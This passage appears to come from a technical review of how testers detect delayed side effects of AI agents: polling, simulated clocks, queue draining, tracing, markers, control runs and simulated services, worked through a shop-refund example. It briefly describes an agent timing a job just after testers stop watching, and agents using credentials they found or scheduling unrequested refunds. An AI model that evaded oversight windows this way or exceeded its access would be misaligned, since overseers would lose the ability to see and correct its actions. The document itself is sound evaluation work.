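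A harness can use the same three answers, but it needs a rule for when the final answer is still "unknown". Mansoor and colleagues' procedure reports failure when it runs out of attempts, which is reasonable for an agent that has to move on. A harness that counted "unknown" as "no side effect" would pass runs on too little evidence. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record, which lists unresolved effects and how the test handled them.

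Polling works better for expected changes than for side effects, because the tester has to know what to look for. Suppose the shop's harness polls the accounting system until the refund appears. It will stop at the first $18 entry and miss a second one that arrives a minute later. To confirm there is only one entry, the harness has to keep checking until no more can arrive.

Polling can also miss a trace that appears and disappears between two checks. If the harness checks every d seconds, starting at a random point, the chance of seeing a trace that lasts L seconds is min(1, L/d). In the version of the refund example where the mail program clears its queue at second 25, the email is in the queue for nine seconds. Polling every five seconds always finds it there, but polling once a minute finds it only 15% of the time.

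Frequent checks are expensive if a language model does them. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to wait for events in simulated web applications, such as a new job posting. On 40-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 agents that slept for a set time between checks cost about ten times as much as those with a tool that waited for a condition on the page ($4.65 against $0.48), and completed fewer tasks (56% against 69%). A harness can keep costs down by polling with ordinary database queries and calling a model only when something changes.

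### How much a longer wait helps

The value of a longer wait depends on the kind of delay. For a job that runs once in every period T, the chance of seeing it during a wait w from a random starting point is min(1, w/T), as in the earlier section on delays. One day of watching catches a weekly job one time in seven. The chance grows in proportion to the wait, up to T, so the first hours of watching add no more than later ones. Takashita checked the formula against a simulated network with a 14-step schedule. Watching for seven steps was enough in 55% of trials, close to the predicted 50%.

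Queues and retries have no fixed period. A common model for them is the exponential distribution, in which the work is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already waited. If the average delay is m, the chance that the effect occurs within a wait w is

P(seen) = 1 − exp(−w/m)

where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The table compares a weekly job with a delay that averages two hours.

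| Length of wait | Weekly job, random start | Delay averaging 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.1% | 8% |
| 2 hours | 1.2% | 63% |
| 6 hours | 3.6% | 95% |
| 1 day | 14% | More than 99.99% |
| 7 days | 100% | More than 99.99% |

Testers can rearrange the formula to find the wait w needed for a chosen probability p: w = m × ln(1/(1 − p)), where m is the average delay and ln is the natural logarithm. If the average delay is two hours, testers need to wait 9.2 hours for a 99% chance of seeing the side effect.

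Real delays are often more uneven than this model assumes. Suppose 95% of a shop's emails take ten seconds on average, while the other 5% run into a fault and take six hours on average. The overall average is about 18 minutes. A two-hour wait would miss about one email in 28, and nearly all the missed emails would belong to the slow group. A tester who put the overall average into the formula would expect to miss only about one in 740. It is safer to estimate the delay for ordinary cases and for retries separately.

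Both formulas also assume that the effect will come eventually. If only a share q of effects are ever triggered, the chance of seeing an effect becomes q × (1 − exp(−w/m)), which never rises above q. In a test shop with no customers, q is zero for any effect that an order triggers.

The formula for periodic jobs also assumes a random start. Takashita points out that if an opponent times the job to run just after the watching ends, any wait shorter than the full period will miss it. An agent that knew its testers watched for ten minutes could schedule a job for the eleventh, so neither formula is reliable against deliberate evasion.

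### Reading and draining pending work

Testers can read a job's entry in the job table instead of waiting for the job to run. The harness compares each list of pending work before and after the test run, just as it does with other tables. These lists include scheduled jobs, queued messages, registered webhooks and running processes, and reading them usually takes no longer than taking any other snapshot.

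Some environments already provide such a list. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents that work over several weeks, agents can list, create, update and delete their own one-time and recurring triggers, and can attach a note explaining what a trigger is for. If a harness read the same list after a run, testers could see when the agent was due to act next and, if there was a note, the agent's stated reason.

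Comparing the lists shows only what changed during the run, so it misses existing jobs such as the midnight program that pays approved invoices. To find those, the tester has to read the whole schedule. Other pending work, such as a retry timer inside a running program or a queue at another company, isn't on any list the tester can read.

An entry in a job table also shows the command but not its results. To see the results, testers can drain the pending work by running all of it before they take the last snapshot. The harness stops the agent, starts the programs that process the queues, runs the scheduled jobs, and continues until nothing is left. It must use replicas of the services, because draining a real mail queue sends real emails.

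A harness can easily stop draining too early, because an empty queue may only mean that a worker has taken the last message and is still processing it. Checking that the queue is empty and then that the worker is idle can still miss work. If the worker adds a new message to the queue and finishes between the two checks, both checks pass even though a message is waiting. The harness can avoid this by pausing the system while it checks, or by confirming that no work started or finished between the two checks.

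Draining a queue may also never end. Two agents that answer each other's messages, like the pair in *Agents of Chaos*, would keep refilling it. The harness needs a limit on the number of rounds and should record whatever is left in the queue when it reaches that limit.

Running a job early can also change its result. If testers ran the shop's weekly refund job early, it would act on today's complaints instead of next week's.

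### Moving the clock forward

Testers can make a job run on its proper date by changing the date that the software reads. Stripe's *Test clocks*, an article by an engineer at the payment company, describes a simulated clock for subscription billing. The tester attaches a customer to the clock and chooses a target time. The software then repeats these steps:

1. Find the next time at which anything attached to the clock is due.
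2. If that time is later than the target, set the clock to the target and stop.
3. Otherwise, carry out what is due, set the clock to that time, and go back to step 1.

The software has to search again after every event because one event can create another. In the article's example, the clock starts at 19:00 with a target of 06:30 the next morning. An event at midnight schedules a new one for 01:30, before the next event already scheduled, at 03:00. A harness that listed the events at 19:00 and ran only those would miss the one at 01:30.

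The target time matters for the same reason. Stripe's *API and advanced usage* gives the example of a $50 monthly subscription that starts on January 1. If the tester moves the clock to February 1, the new invoice exists but is still a draft. The customer pays only after the clock moves forward another hour. In the shop, each of the weekly job's refunds would trigger an accounting entry about two hours later, so testers who stopped the clock exactly on day 7 would see the refunds but not the entries. A better target is one full period plus the longest follow-on delay they know about.

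Testers can also save time by shortening the delay itself, for example by replacing a seven-day trial with one that lasts a few minutes, but this can remove the effect they want to see. Stripe normally sends a notice three days before a trial ends, but according to its *Test your Billing integration*, a short trial can end before the background program that sends the notice detects it. With a simulated clock, the trial keeps its full length.

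Companies that write software for long business processes have similar tools. According to Temporal's developer guide *Testing*, the company's test server can skip timers, so a process designed to last months finishes in seconds. The server does not skip time while an activity, such as a call to another service, is running.

This restriction matters because moving the clock can produce side effects that the agent didn't cause. Suppose a program has sent a payment request and will try again if it gets no reply within 60 seconds. If the harness moves the clock forward a week in the meantime, the program treats the request as timed out and sends another, so the customer may pay twice.

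*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the agent's own software as well as to the test environment. Its clock runs at normal speed while the agent or a background job is busy, and jumps to the next scheduled event when everything is idle. When a program reads the date from the operating system, a tool called libfaketime supplies the simulated time instead. This lets the scheduled jobs in Claude Code and a similar program, Hermes, run on simulated dates without changes to either program's code.

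In 100 runs of a benchmark that spans 40 calendar days, the median run took 5.9 hours. Jung and colleagues traced one longer run in detail and found that its clock jumped 70 times, skipping 39.5 days in 22 seconds of real time. One jump took a second and moved the agent 15.6 hours ahead, from the end of a working day to a memory clean-up at two in the morning. The agent spent almost all of the run's 11 hours working rather than waiting. For a task as short as the mug refund, a simulated week could take minutes.

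### When clocks disagree

A simulated clock is reliable only if it controls every system involved in the effect. Suppose testers move the shop's clock forward eight days, but the accounting system belongs to another company and runs in real time. The shop's weekly job refunds several orders. The accounting system records the refunds two real hours later, but the harness takes its snapshot after only five minutes. Because the shop's records show that eight days have passed, testers could wrongly conclude that the refunds will never appear in the accounting system.

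This can happen even within one company's product. Stripe's test clocks do not collect payments by bank debit while they advance. Stripe warns that a subscription whose payment is going to fail still has the status "active" when the clock reaches its target, because Stripe hasn't yet tried to collect the money. A tester who checks only at that moment will miss the failure, which happens later in real time.

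According to the same guide, a request to list all invoices leaves out those that belong to a test clock by default. A harness that built its snapshots from that list would miss every invoice the clock created, and its state diff could be clean. To include those invoices, the harness has to request them by specific customer or clock.

The harness should also confirm that the clock reached its target, or it could take its snapshot halfway through the simulated month. Stripe's clock takes a few seconds to advance and sends a "ready" event when it has finished. Stripe's *Test Clocks*, a reference page for developers, also lists an event for a failed advance. Each advance covers at most two billing periods, so a year of monthly payments takes at least six advances.

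Jung and colleagues claim only that their method works for the dynamically linked programs they tested. These programs load shared system code when they start, which lets libfaketime replace the time functions. A program with its own built-in copy of that code can bypass libfaketime and continue on real time. A simple safeguard is to read the date from every component after each jump and compare the results.

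Kim and colleagues apply the same constant time offset to the application server, the database and the browser, so that all three agree on the current date. This matters if, for example, a booking page offers dates relative to today. Time still passes at its normal rate, so a weekly job does not run any sooner.

Temporal's test server uses one clock for a whole test environment, so if two runs share an environment, skipping ahead in one also skips ahead in the other. Temporal's *TestWorkflowEnvironment* recommends running tests one at a time or giving each its own environment. It also warns that the time-skipping server lacks some functions of the regular one and may occasionally behave differently. A run with a surprising result is worth repeating on the regular server, even though timers there take their full time.

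### Effects that wait for an event

Moving the clock forward does not produce new orders or email replies, so if an effect depends on such an event, testers have to supply it themselves. They can use the list of pending work to choose which events to supply. For the agent that registered an outside address to receive every new order, one test order would show what data leaves the shop.

The test order should be as real as the environment allows. Stripe lets developers send artificial event notices to their own software to check whether it reacts, but the data in these notices does not correspond to any actual subscription. To test the whole chain, Stripe recommends creating a subscription in its test environment and then upgrading or canceling it. It also tells developers not to rely on notices arriving in a particular sequence, so a careful tester would try more than one sequence.

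Test environments can produce some events automatically. In one *Gaia2* task that Jung and colleagues ran on their clock, the agent invites four people to a film night and messages the user to say which day it chose. The four replies arrive 107 to 200 seconds after that message, so their timing depends on when the agent sends it. Across the researchers' evaluations, the software delivered all 13,050 of the benchmark's scheduled events. Of the events whose timing they could check, 98.7% came after the specified delay.

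A script can only include events that its author thought of, which makes instructions in an agent's memory especially hard to cover.

### Coming back days later

The slowest method is to leave the environment running and take more snapshots hours or days later. Testers don't need to know how an effect arises to detect it this way. The snapshots will show changes made by a scheduled job, a slow retry or a forgotten process, as long as the change falls inside the observation boundary and its trace lasts until the next snapshot.

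If traces last, one snapshot on day 8 finds the same changes as eight days of continuous polling, so the wait w in the formulas runs until the final snapshot. Earlier snapshots are still useful because they narrow down when a change happened and may catch traces that disappear. Testers could space the snapshots widely, for example at one minute, ten minutes, two hours, one day and eight days.

To catch late side effects, testers have to keep the environment running after the task ends. Agent-Diff's harness deletes its database after scoring, so testers can't check it later. Suspending a virtual machine to save money doesn't work either, because its jobs and processes stop until someone resumes it. If testers waited six hours after each of Agent-Diff's 224 tasks before starting the next, the waiting would take 56 days. If each task had its own copy of the environment, all the waits could overlap.

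Separate copies also keep a late effect from affecting the next run. Casheekar and Tangirala stress that waiting and separation solve different problems. Waiting for a write to finish doesn't keep its result out of the next run, and even perfect isolation between runs doesn't ensure that their writes have finished.

Testers face a trade-off in how lifelike to make the copy. In a shop with real customers, eight days of ordinary orders and refunds would make the few changes the agent caused hard to find. Those changes are much easier to see in a copy without customers, but some effects appear only when an order triggers them, and that copy never produces any orders. A reasonable compromise is to run a short, fixed list of test orders in a copy without customers, and to run the same list in a second copy that the agent has never touched.

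### Choosing a method for the refund

The table shows how these methods apply to the refund example if the testers can read the shop's database, the scheduler, the mail queue, the customer's inbox and the accounting system, and start when the agent finishes at 30 seconds.

| Method | Real time needed | Email delivered at 5 minutes | Accounting entry at 2 hours | Refunds by the weekly job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
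| Wait for the page to settle | Up to 10 seconds | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Poll for 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Found | Missed | Missed |
| List pending work | Seconds | Found in the queue, if still unsent | Only the webhook, which existed before | The job, but not its refunds |
| Drain pending work | Minutes | Found | Found only if the harness can also run the accounting system's work | Found, for today's orders |
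| Advance the clock by 8 days | Minutes | Found, if the mail program shares the clock | Found, if the accounting system shares the clock | Found, if any orders match |
| Take a snapshot after 8 days | 8 days | Found | Found | Found, if any orders match |

If the accounting delay varied around an average of two hours, ten minutes of polling would catch the entry 8% of the time and six hours would catch it 95%. Waiting overnight is practical for this effect because it requires no simulated clock and no access to the other company's queue.

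For the weekly job, reading the job table is usually better than waiting. Let r be the chance that a tester or a verifier recognizes the problem from the job's entry, and let h be the chance that the job finds an order to refund when it runs. Reading catches the problem more often than waiting for a time w if

r > h × min(1, w/T)

If testers start at a random time and wait one day, the right-hand side is at most 1/7, so reading the entry is better if it reveals the problem more than one time in seven. The agent's own job first runs after a full week, so any shorter wait would miss it, but a closed-world check that covers the job table fails the run immediately.

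Reading the job table is less useful when an entry doesn't show what the job will do. The command might only start a script, or wake an agent that then decides what to do. The entry may also be legitimate, like the one for the midnight program that pays approved invoices. That entry looks the same whether the program will pay the supplier once or twice, so testers would do better to move the clock past midnight and count the payments.

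## How can a change in another system be traced back to the agent?

The payment record shows that a supplier was paid twice, but not whether the agent was involved, because the midnight program ran under its own login, hours after the agent stopped. To show that the agent caused the double payment, testers need a chain of records linking the agent's tool call to the payment, or a comparison with a run in which the agent did nothing.

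### Passing an identifier with each request

Software companies build such chains with distributed tracing, a method for finding faults in systems made of many services. Each request carries an identifier, and every service that handles the request writes the identifier in its own records. The records that share an identifier are together called a trace.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the organization that sets technical standards for the web, defines the format. A request carries a line called traceparent, such as:

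`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The W3C traceparent header has four parts: a version number, a trace ID for the whole chain of work, a parent ID for the sender's request, and a set of flags. Random trace IDs are long enough that two runs will practically never share one.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, uses this format by default. It records each piece of work as a span, which has its own ID. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains how the IDs move between services. In the refund example, the steps would be:

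1. The test harness creates a trace ID for the run and a span for each tool call.
2. The refund request to the shop carries the trace ID and the ID of the tool call's span.
3. The shop's software starts its own span under the same trace ID and records the tool call's span as its parent.
4. When the shop contacts another service, it sends the same trace ID with the ID of its own span.

A tester who searches for the trace ID gets a tree of spans with the tool call at the top. OpenTelemetry can also add the trace ID to ordinary log entries, so the same search finds them too.

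The W3C standard requires tracing tools that receive a traceparent line to send one with their outgoing requests, but it can't ensure that a service keeps records. A flag in that line indicates that the sender may have recorded the request, but W3C warns that setting it doesn't guarantee that later services will record it too. Many services keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If two services each keep a random 10% and choose independently, both will have records for only 1% of requests. Testers should therefore keep every trace on the systems they control.

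### Connecting work that waits in a queue

A tree of spans works less well for queued messages, because a span can have only one parent. A worker might send 50 emails in one batch, and different operations may have queued them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans* therefore uses links by default. A link points from one span to another, which may belong to a different trace.

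When a program queues a message, it attaches the current trace and span IDs as a "creation context". When a worker takes the message, perhaps hours later, the worker's span links back to that context. In the refund example, the span for sending the email would link to the span in which the agent queued it.

If the context is missing, nobody can directly match the worker's records to the sender's. The conventions are still in development and don't specify how to attach the context to a message, so testers have to find out what their own queue software does.

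A scheduled job has the same problem, because a cron table entry has no field for a trace ID. To fix this, the harness could change the scheduling tool to add the run's label to every command the agent schedules. When the weekly job runs on day 7, it would start a new trace that includes the label.

### Traces in agent software

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for requests between agents and other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits.

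The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves a place for the traceparent line in each request's metadata, according to its *Overview* (2026). Some developers were already putting the line there, but the MCP proposal for the change warns that a variant name would break traces because the receiving software wouldn't recognize it. With a standard name, a trace can follow a tool call from the agent's software through the MCP server (the program that offers the tool) to the services that server calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

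But the line is optional, and developers may still have to do some work to use it. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* describes a kit that passes the line to the tool unchanged, but developers must connect it to their own tracing. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* covers a kit that adds the line to outgoing tool calls automatically. The kit's server part works only for MCP servers running in the same process as the agent, so a remote server needs its own tracing.

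The July version also removed session IDs, which testers may have relied on to group one agent's calls. Previously, a server could give a client a session ID, and the client included it in every later request. Now each request is independent, and a server must not assume that two requests on the same connection belong to the same conversation. Request IDs can't reliably group calls, because a client may reuse one after receiving the response. The client's name can't either, because the client supplies it and nothing in the protocol verifies it. The harness therefore has to put its own run label or trace ID on every call.

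An official extension to MCP lets a server answer a long-running tool call with a task handle, which the client uses later to check on progress. The July version dropped the request that listed all tasks, because without sessions a server can't safely limit the list to one client. A test harness therefore has to save every handle as it arrives so that it can check later which tasks are unfinished.

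OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also defines spans for creating and running an agent, with fields for the agent's ID and the conversation's ID. Recording the messages is optional, so a trace may show that the agent ran without showing what it read. The conventions are still in development, and the software company TrueFoundry points out that the spans appear only if the agent's software produces them. Sometimes two layers of software record the same call, so testers should check that the two spans have different refund numbers before reporting a duplicate refund.

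### A separate credential for each run

Outside services rarely share their internal traces, but many keep an audit log that customers can read. The log lists each action with its time and the account or API key used (an API key is a secret string that a program sends to identify itself). If the harness creates a new key for every run, testers can filter the log by key to see what each run did.

If the key appears in the log on day 7, after the run has ended, some program is still acting with the run's access. Revoking the key when the agent finishes is safer with a real service, but the weekly job would then fail, and the testers wouldn't learn which orders it would have refunded.

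A key identifies only the program that uses it. In the refund example, the agent calls the shop's software, which contacts the payment company with the shop's own key. The payment company's log therefore shows only that the request came from the shop, not which agent or employee asked for the refund. Testers can trace a refund to a particular run by giving each run its own copy of the shop's software with its own payment key.

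Company systems often use such shared service accounts, and there is no general way to identify who acted through one. *HANSARD*, a 2026 design for investigating incidents that involve several agents, notes that no identity standard in production use traces an authorization back to the person who gave it. An agent can also use a credential it has found, as OpenAI's agents did when they first wrote to Hugging Face. Searching only for the run's own key would miss changes made this way, so testers should also search by time and network address.

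### Marker values and callback addresses

A marker is a unique value that testers place in the test data and search for later. For example, the customer with the broken mug could have an email address that no other run uses. Any system that contains the address must have received it, directly or indirectly, from that run. If the order, the support ticket and the agent's memory each had a different marker, testers could also tell which of them the data came from.

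Markers need to be long enough to be unique. Eight random hexadecimal characters allow about 4.3 billion values, so a particular one has about a 0.2% chance of appearing by accident among ten million unrelated values. An ordinary order amount such as $18 would match many unrelated records.

Searching for a marker needs no cooperation from the services in between, as long as they copy it unchanged. But a system might shorten or encrypt the marker, and a language model might leave it out of a summary. Testers also can't search systems they don't have access to. If an agent passes a customer's details to an unknown company, testers can't search that company's systems for the marker, even though it is there.

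Web security testers use callback addresses when a website might act on an input without showing any result, a method called out-of-band testing. They enter an internet address unique to that test and monitor a server they control. If the website contacts the address, even days later when an employee opens a report, the server records the time and the address used, which identifies the test.

Agent testers can put a unique web address in a document, a customer profile or a webhook setting, so that any request to that address can be traced back to the test. The server at that address has to stay on after the run, since the most interesting requests may come late.

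A request to the server shows that some program used the address, and it may include the data that program sent. A lookup of the server's name shows only that something tried to find the server, and it usually comes from an intermediary rather than the original machine. A request can also come from an email filter or security scanner that opens links automatically, much as security vendors ran the malicious package on PyPI. If nothing contacts the server, a firewall may have blocked the attempt.

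### Outgoing network traffic

Network logs list each connection that leaves the test machine, with its time, destination and amount of data. They don't depend on the agent's own account or on its tools being traced, so general network monitoring was able to reveal the AISI incident in July. Most connections are encrypted, though, so the log would show that the shop contacted the payment company but not that it refunded $18.

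Recording traffic on the machine itself can reveal more. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of a tool that observes running Linux programs without changing their code. It can recognize common kinds of requests, but OpenTelemetry says developers still need to add their own recording for things like business events.

A network log records only the requests that leave the test machine, so it misses the webhook that the payment company then sends directly to the accounting system.

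### Following the refund

The table traces the $18 from the agent's tool call to the accounting entry. In this example, the run has its own copy of the shop with its own payment key.

| Step | Record | Connection to the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calls the refund tool | Harness log: run label, trace ID, order number, amount | None: the chain starts here |
| Shop's software asks for the refund | Shop's log: trace ID, order number, and the refund number from the reply | Trace ID |
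| Payment company refunds $18 | Audit log: the run's payment key, refund number | Refund number |
| Payment company sends the webhook | Delivery log: refund number, time, receiving address | Refund number |
| Accounting system accepts the webhook | Log of incoming notices: refund number, new trace ID | Refund number |
| Worker writes the entry two hours later | Accounting entry: refund number, amount | Refund number, or a link to the notice |

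The trace ID covers only the first two rows. The payment company starts the webhook as a new request, which carries the shop's trace ID only if the company saved it with the refund. The refund number connects the remaining steps, and only the shop's log has both identifiers.

If the shop's log left out the refund number, the testers would have to match records by amount and time. Suppose the shop makes six other $18 refunds an hour at random times, and the testers search within five minutes either side of the tool call. They would find one unrelated refund on average, and at least one 63% of the time. Using a separate payment key for each run removes this ambiguity, because it excludes refunds from every other run.

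### Where the chain breaks

Traces often stop where one organization's systems meet another's, sometimes on purpose. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies consider not sending trace IDs to outside services, since the IDs may reveal how their systems work. It also suggests ignoring IDs from untrusted sources, because an attacker can forge them. Some services replace the trace ID for privacy. They can link the new trace to the old one, but a tester needs access to the service's records to follow that link.

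The chance of losing the identifier grows with each handover. If a chain has five handovers and each keeps the identifier 95% of the time, independently of the others, the identifier reaches the end of the chain 77% of the time.

Audit logs can lag like any other records. One precaution is to make a harmless, labeled request after the agent has finished and wait for it to appear in the log. This works only if the service adds entries in order. Logs can also be deleted before a slow effect appears. If a service keeps its audit log for 30 days and a job first runs on day 45, the entry showing who created the job will already be gone.

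A change is hardest to trace back to the agent when a person made it after reading something the agent wrote. Suppose the customer reads the refund email, thinks it refers to a different order, and asks for another refund. An employee approves it. The new refund has the employee's login and a new trace ID, and only the order number and the email thread connect it to the agent. Someone has to read the messages to judge whether the agent's email caused the misunderstanding. *HANSARD* describes a similar problem among agents, which influence one another through ordinary language in ways that operating-system tracing doesn't show.

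A trace also breaks when an agent leaves a note in its memory, because the later session that reads the note starts a new trace. This is easier to fix, because the harness can store the run's label with the note, and the memory software can link the new trace to that run whenever it loads the note.

### How complete are agents' records?

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes two measures of a record. Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in it, and Record Fidelity measures whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. In the refund example, the agent takes four actions (the refund, the job, the email and the note), so a log that lists three of them covers 75%. If the entry for the job leaves out its command, the log still covers the job, but the testers can't tell what the job does.

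No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure what share of agents' effects in outside systems their traces capture. The nearest figure is from Setia and colleagues, whose transcript judge found 60% of harms. That figure covers only harms inside test environments, and it also depends on how well the judge model assessed what it read. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compares logging methods by features, such as whether they record the agent's permissions, but a method with all these features can still miss calls that bypass it.

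Tamper protection can show that nobody altered a log's entries, but *HANSARD* notes that it can't prove the log is complete. An empty log is also ambiguous. An empty dashboard, for example, can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

Even a complete list of actions may not show whether an effect was a side effect, because that depends on what the user asked for. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history that shows a sent message but not which request authorized the recipient. Testers should keep the task's wording and its permitted changes with the trace. The same paper warns against keeping everything, since detailed logs can expose private records and credentials to people who don't need them.

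### Comparing with runs without the agent

A chain of records shows how an effect came about, but not always whether it would have happened without the agent. To find that out, testers need a control run without the agent that has the same starting data, clock settings, test orders and duration.

Two controls are better than one for the refund. Nobody touches the order in the idle control, while in the scripted control a simple program makes the requested refund and does nothing else. In this example, a fault in the accounting system makes it record every refund twice.

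| Effect | Idle control | Scripted refund | Agent | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly sales report | Yes | Yes | Yes | The shop's normal schedule |
| First accounting entry for $18 | No | Yes | Yes | The requested refund |
| Second accounting entry for $18 | No | Yes | Yes | The requested refund, through the accounting fault |
| Refunds of other orders on day 7 | No | No | Yes | Something the agent added |

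If the testers had run only the idle control, they might have blamed the agent's behavior for the second accounting entry. The scripted control shows that any refund would have produced it. The shop still has to fix the fault, but replacing the agent wouldn't help.

Some effects occur only in some runs, so testers need to repeat both conditions. Let p₁ be the share of agent runs with the effect and p₀ the share of control runs with it. If the agent never prevents the effect, the share of cases in the agent runs that wouldn't have happened without it is

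(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose an unexpected refund appears in 6 of 20 agent runs and 1 of 20 control runs. The agent then caused an estimated (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.30 = 83% of the refunds in its runs, or five of the six. With so few runs, chance alone would produce at least this large an excess in the agent runs about 5% of the time. The estimate doesn't identify which five refunds the agent caused, so testers would still need the trace or the payment key for each one.

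Testers can rarely run matched controls when the effect occurs in a real outside service such as GitHub, so they depend mostly on credentials, markers and the service's own logs.

A control can also hide something the agent did. Suppose the agent deletes an old draft invoice that the shop's nightly clean-up would have deleted anyway. The next morning the draft is missing from both copies, so the comparison shows no effect, although the agent's log shows the deletion.

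*HANSARD* describes a formal measure for such cases, which gives an action a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the action made the difference. Here, only the clean-up would have to be switched off, so k is 1 and the agent's responsibility is one half. This number is hard to use for assigning blame, because a study found that no formal measure consistently matched people's judgments. Comparing snapshots of both copies taken before the nightly clean-up is more useful, because only the agent's copy would be missing the draft.

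## Should outside services be simulated, real, or held back until effects are checked?

Traces, separate payment keys and control runs work best when testers own every system involved, which is rare. In the refund example, the payment company is a separate business, so the testers have to decide where the agent's refund request will go. They can build a simulated payment service, connect the agent to the real one, or add a holding stage that records the agent's requested changes and releases them only after a check.

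### How faithful is a simulated service?

Testers can read all of a simulated service's records and reset it after every run, but it reacts only in ways that someone has programmed.

Agent-Diff's replicas show what this can leave out. Pysklo and colleagues treat a service as a function f that takes a request r and a state S, and returns a new state and an output. A replica f̂ is good enough if

f̂(r, S) = f(r, S)

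for every state and every request that the benchmark's tasks use. The equation covers only the service's own records and its reply to the agent. A replica can therefore satisfy it without ever sending a notification or a webhook, which fits the decision to treat notifications as irrelevant to scoring. Each task also uses just one of the four services, so there is no second system in which a reaction could appear. If the shop's testers built their payment service this way, the accounting entry would never arrive, however long they waited.

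Pysklo and colleagues checked the replicas by sending identical requests to the real services and comparing the structure of the replies, such as field names, data types and error codes. *MIRAGE* (2026), which simulates the services that a program depends on, also tests whether the values are right. For example, a reply that reports a refund of $81 instead of $18 would pass a check of structure alone.

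*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compared its five simulated office services with recordings from real accounts, including the changes each request makes. The team found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services. But each simulated service runs separately and shares no data with the others. In Google's real products, inviting a guest to a calendar event can send an email, which separate simulations would reproduce only if someone connected the calendar to the email service.

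Other simulations leave reactions out on purpose. *CUA-Gym* (2026) replaces outgoing network calls with changes inside the simulated app, and uses fixed stand-ins for push notifications and payment processing. The system in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, returns a made-up reply in the right format whenever the agent calls a tool that changes data. It runs 100 conversations in less than ten minutes and caught failed tool calls, but the paper acknowledges that side effects, delays and stored data remain untested. Replies that always come at once are also unrealistic, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) recommends adding timeouts and unpredictable retries.

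A faulty simulation can prevent the behavior that testers are looking for. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), broad searches returned only the 50 records that best complied with the agent's instructions, so the agent could not reach the forbidden records whatever it tried. No test failed, and the researchers found the fault by asking how their sandbox might be protecting the agent. Three other silent faults turned up during the pilot. The researchers invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45.

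Comparing a simulation with the real service reduces its errors but can't show that none are left. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues this about models of the world in general. The limit matters a great deal for side effects, because the reactions missing from a simulation are often ones its builders didn't know about.

### Reactions written in advance

Testers can add the reactions they know about. *ARE* (2025) describes Meta's Agents Research Environments, the platform that runs *Gaia2*. The platform can trigger timed and conditional events while the agent is working. In one Gaia2 task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

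The agent learns of events through notifications, and testers choose which events produce one. At the lowest setting, the agent hears only from the user. The medium setting, Gaia2's default, adds emails, messages and calendar events, and the highest setting notifies the agent of every event. The agent can still look for changes it wasn't told about, for example by opening the inbox.

The simulated clock keeps running while the model thinks, so a slow model can miss a deadline. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting solved none of the time-sensitive tasks under this rule, but solved 34.4% when its thinking took no simulated time. Newer models still fail most of these tasks. Jung and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and agent software, and none solved much more than a third.

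This design could produce the shop's accounting entry with an event that adds $18 to the books two hours after any refund. It would not produce a second entry caused by a fault in the accounting software unless the person who wrote the event knew about the fault. People wrote Gaia2's events by hand, as part of a graph of expected actions and outside events for each scenario.

The two-hour delay is also a problem. A scenario ends when the agent reports that it has finished and no more user messages are scheduled, and the clock stops between turns, so an event due two hours after the agent's last message would never happen. Even if it did, the entry would not affect the verdict, because Gaia2's verifier compares only the agent's own writes with the expected ones.

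Gaia2 also lets only the scenario schedule events, so it cannot include jobs that the agent's software creates. Jung and colleagues' system, SCLATE, accepts events from both the scenario and the agent's software. To check it, they ran 50 Gaia2 scenarios on SCLATE and on Gaia2's original software. Every scheduled event arrived in the same order and within two seconds of its due time, and the pass rates overlapped. These results show that SCLATE reproduces Gaia2 well, but they do not measure how closely either one resembles a real phone or shop.

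### What a real service adds

A real service can react to an agent's actions in ways the testers don't know about. WorkArena, for example, runs its tasks on remotely hosted copies of the actual ServiceNow software, so ServiceNow's own rules apply to each form the agent submits. But testers can read and restore only what their account permits, and they can't copy the company's servers before and after a run.

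Live services also change between runs. Pysklo and colleagues note that benchmarks connected to them have to look up the correct answer again for each run. And an effect on a live service can reach strangers, as it did in the incidents of 2026.

Test versions of real software avoid some of this. Stripe's test environment runs the company's software without moving money, so a test refund can trigger a real webhook. Testers can also mix designs, since Agents Research Environments can connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol. The shop could use the payment company's test environment and simulate everything else.

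A practice version also helps testers build a simulation. They could make one refund in the practice version, record every webhook and its delay, and program the same reactions into the simulation. This would include reactions they had not thought of, but only those that one ordinary refund triggers.

### Holding writes until someone has checked them

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a holding stage called EffectMatch. They built it to protect working systems, but a test harness could use the same method. In their main example, an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid:

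1. Before the agent acts, the application that gave it the task fixes the approved outcome A. Here, A is one change, from "pending" to "paid". The agent has no say in it.
2. EffectMatch checks every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it can neither record nor block one of them, it refuses to start.
3. It runs the command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel together.
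4. It records the observed outcome E, including changes made by triggers, which are rules that make the database carry out further changes automatically. It forces any postponed triggers to run before the comparison.
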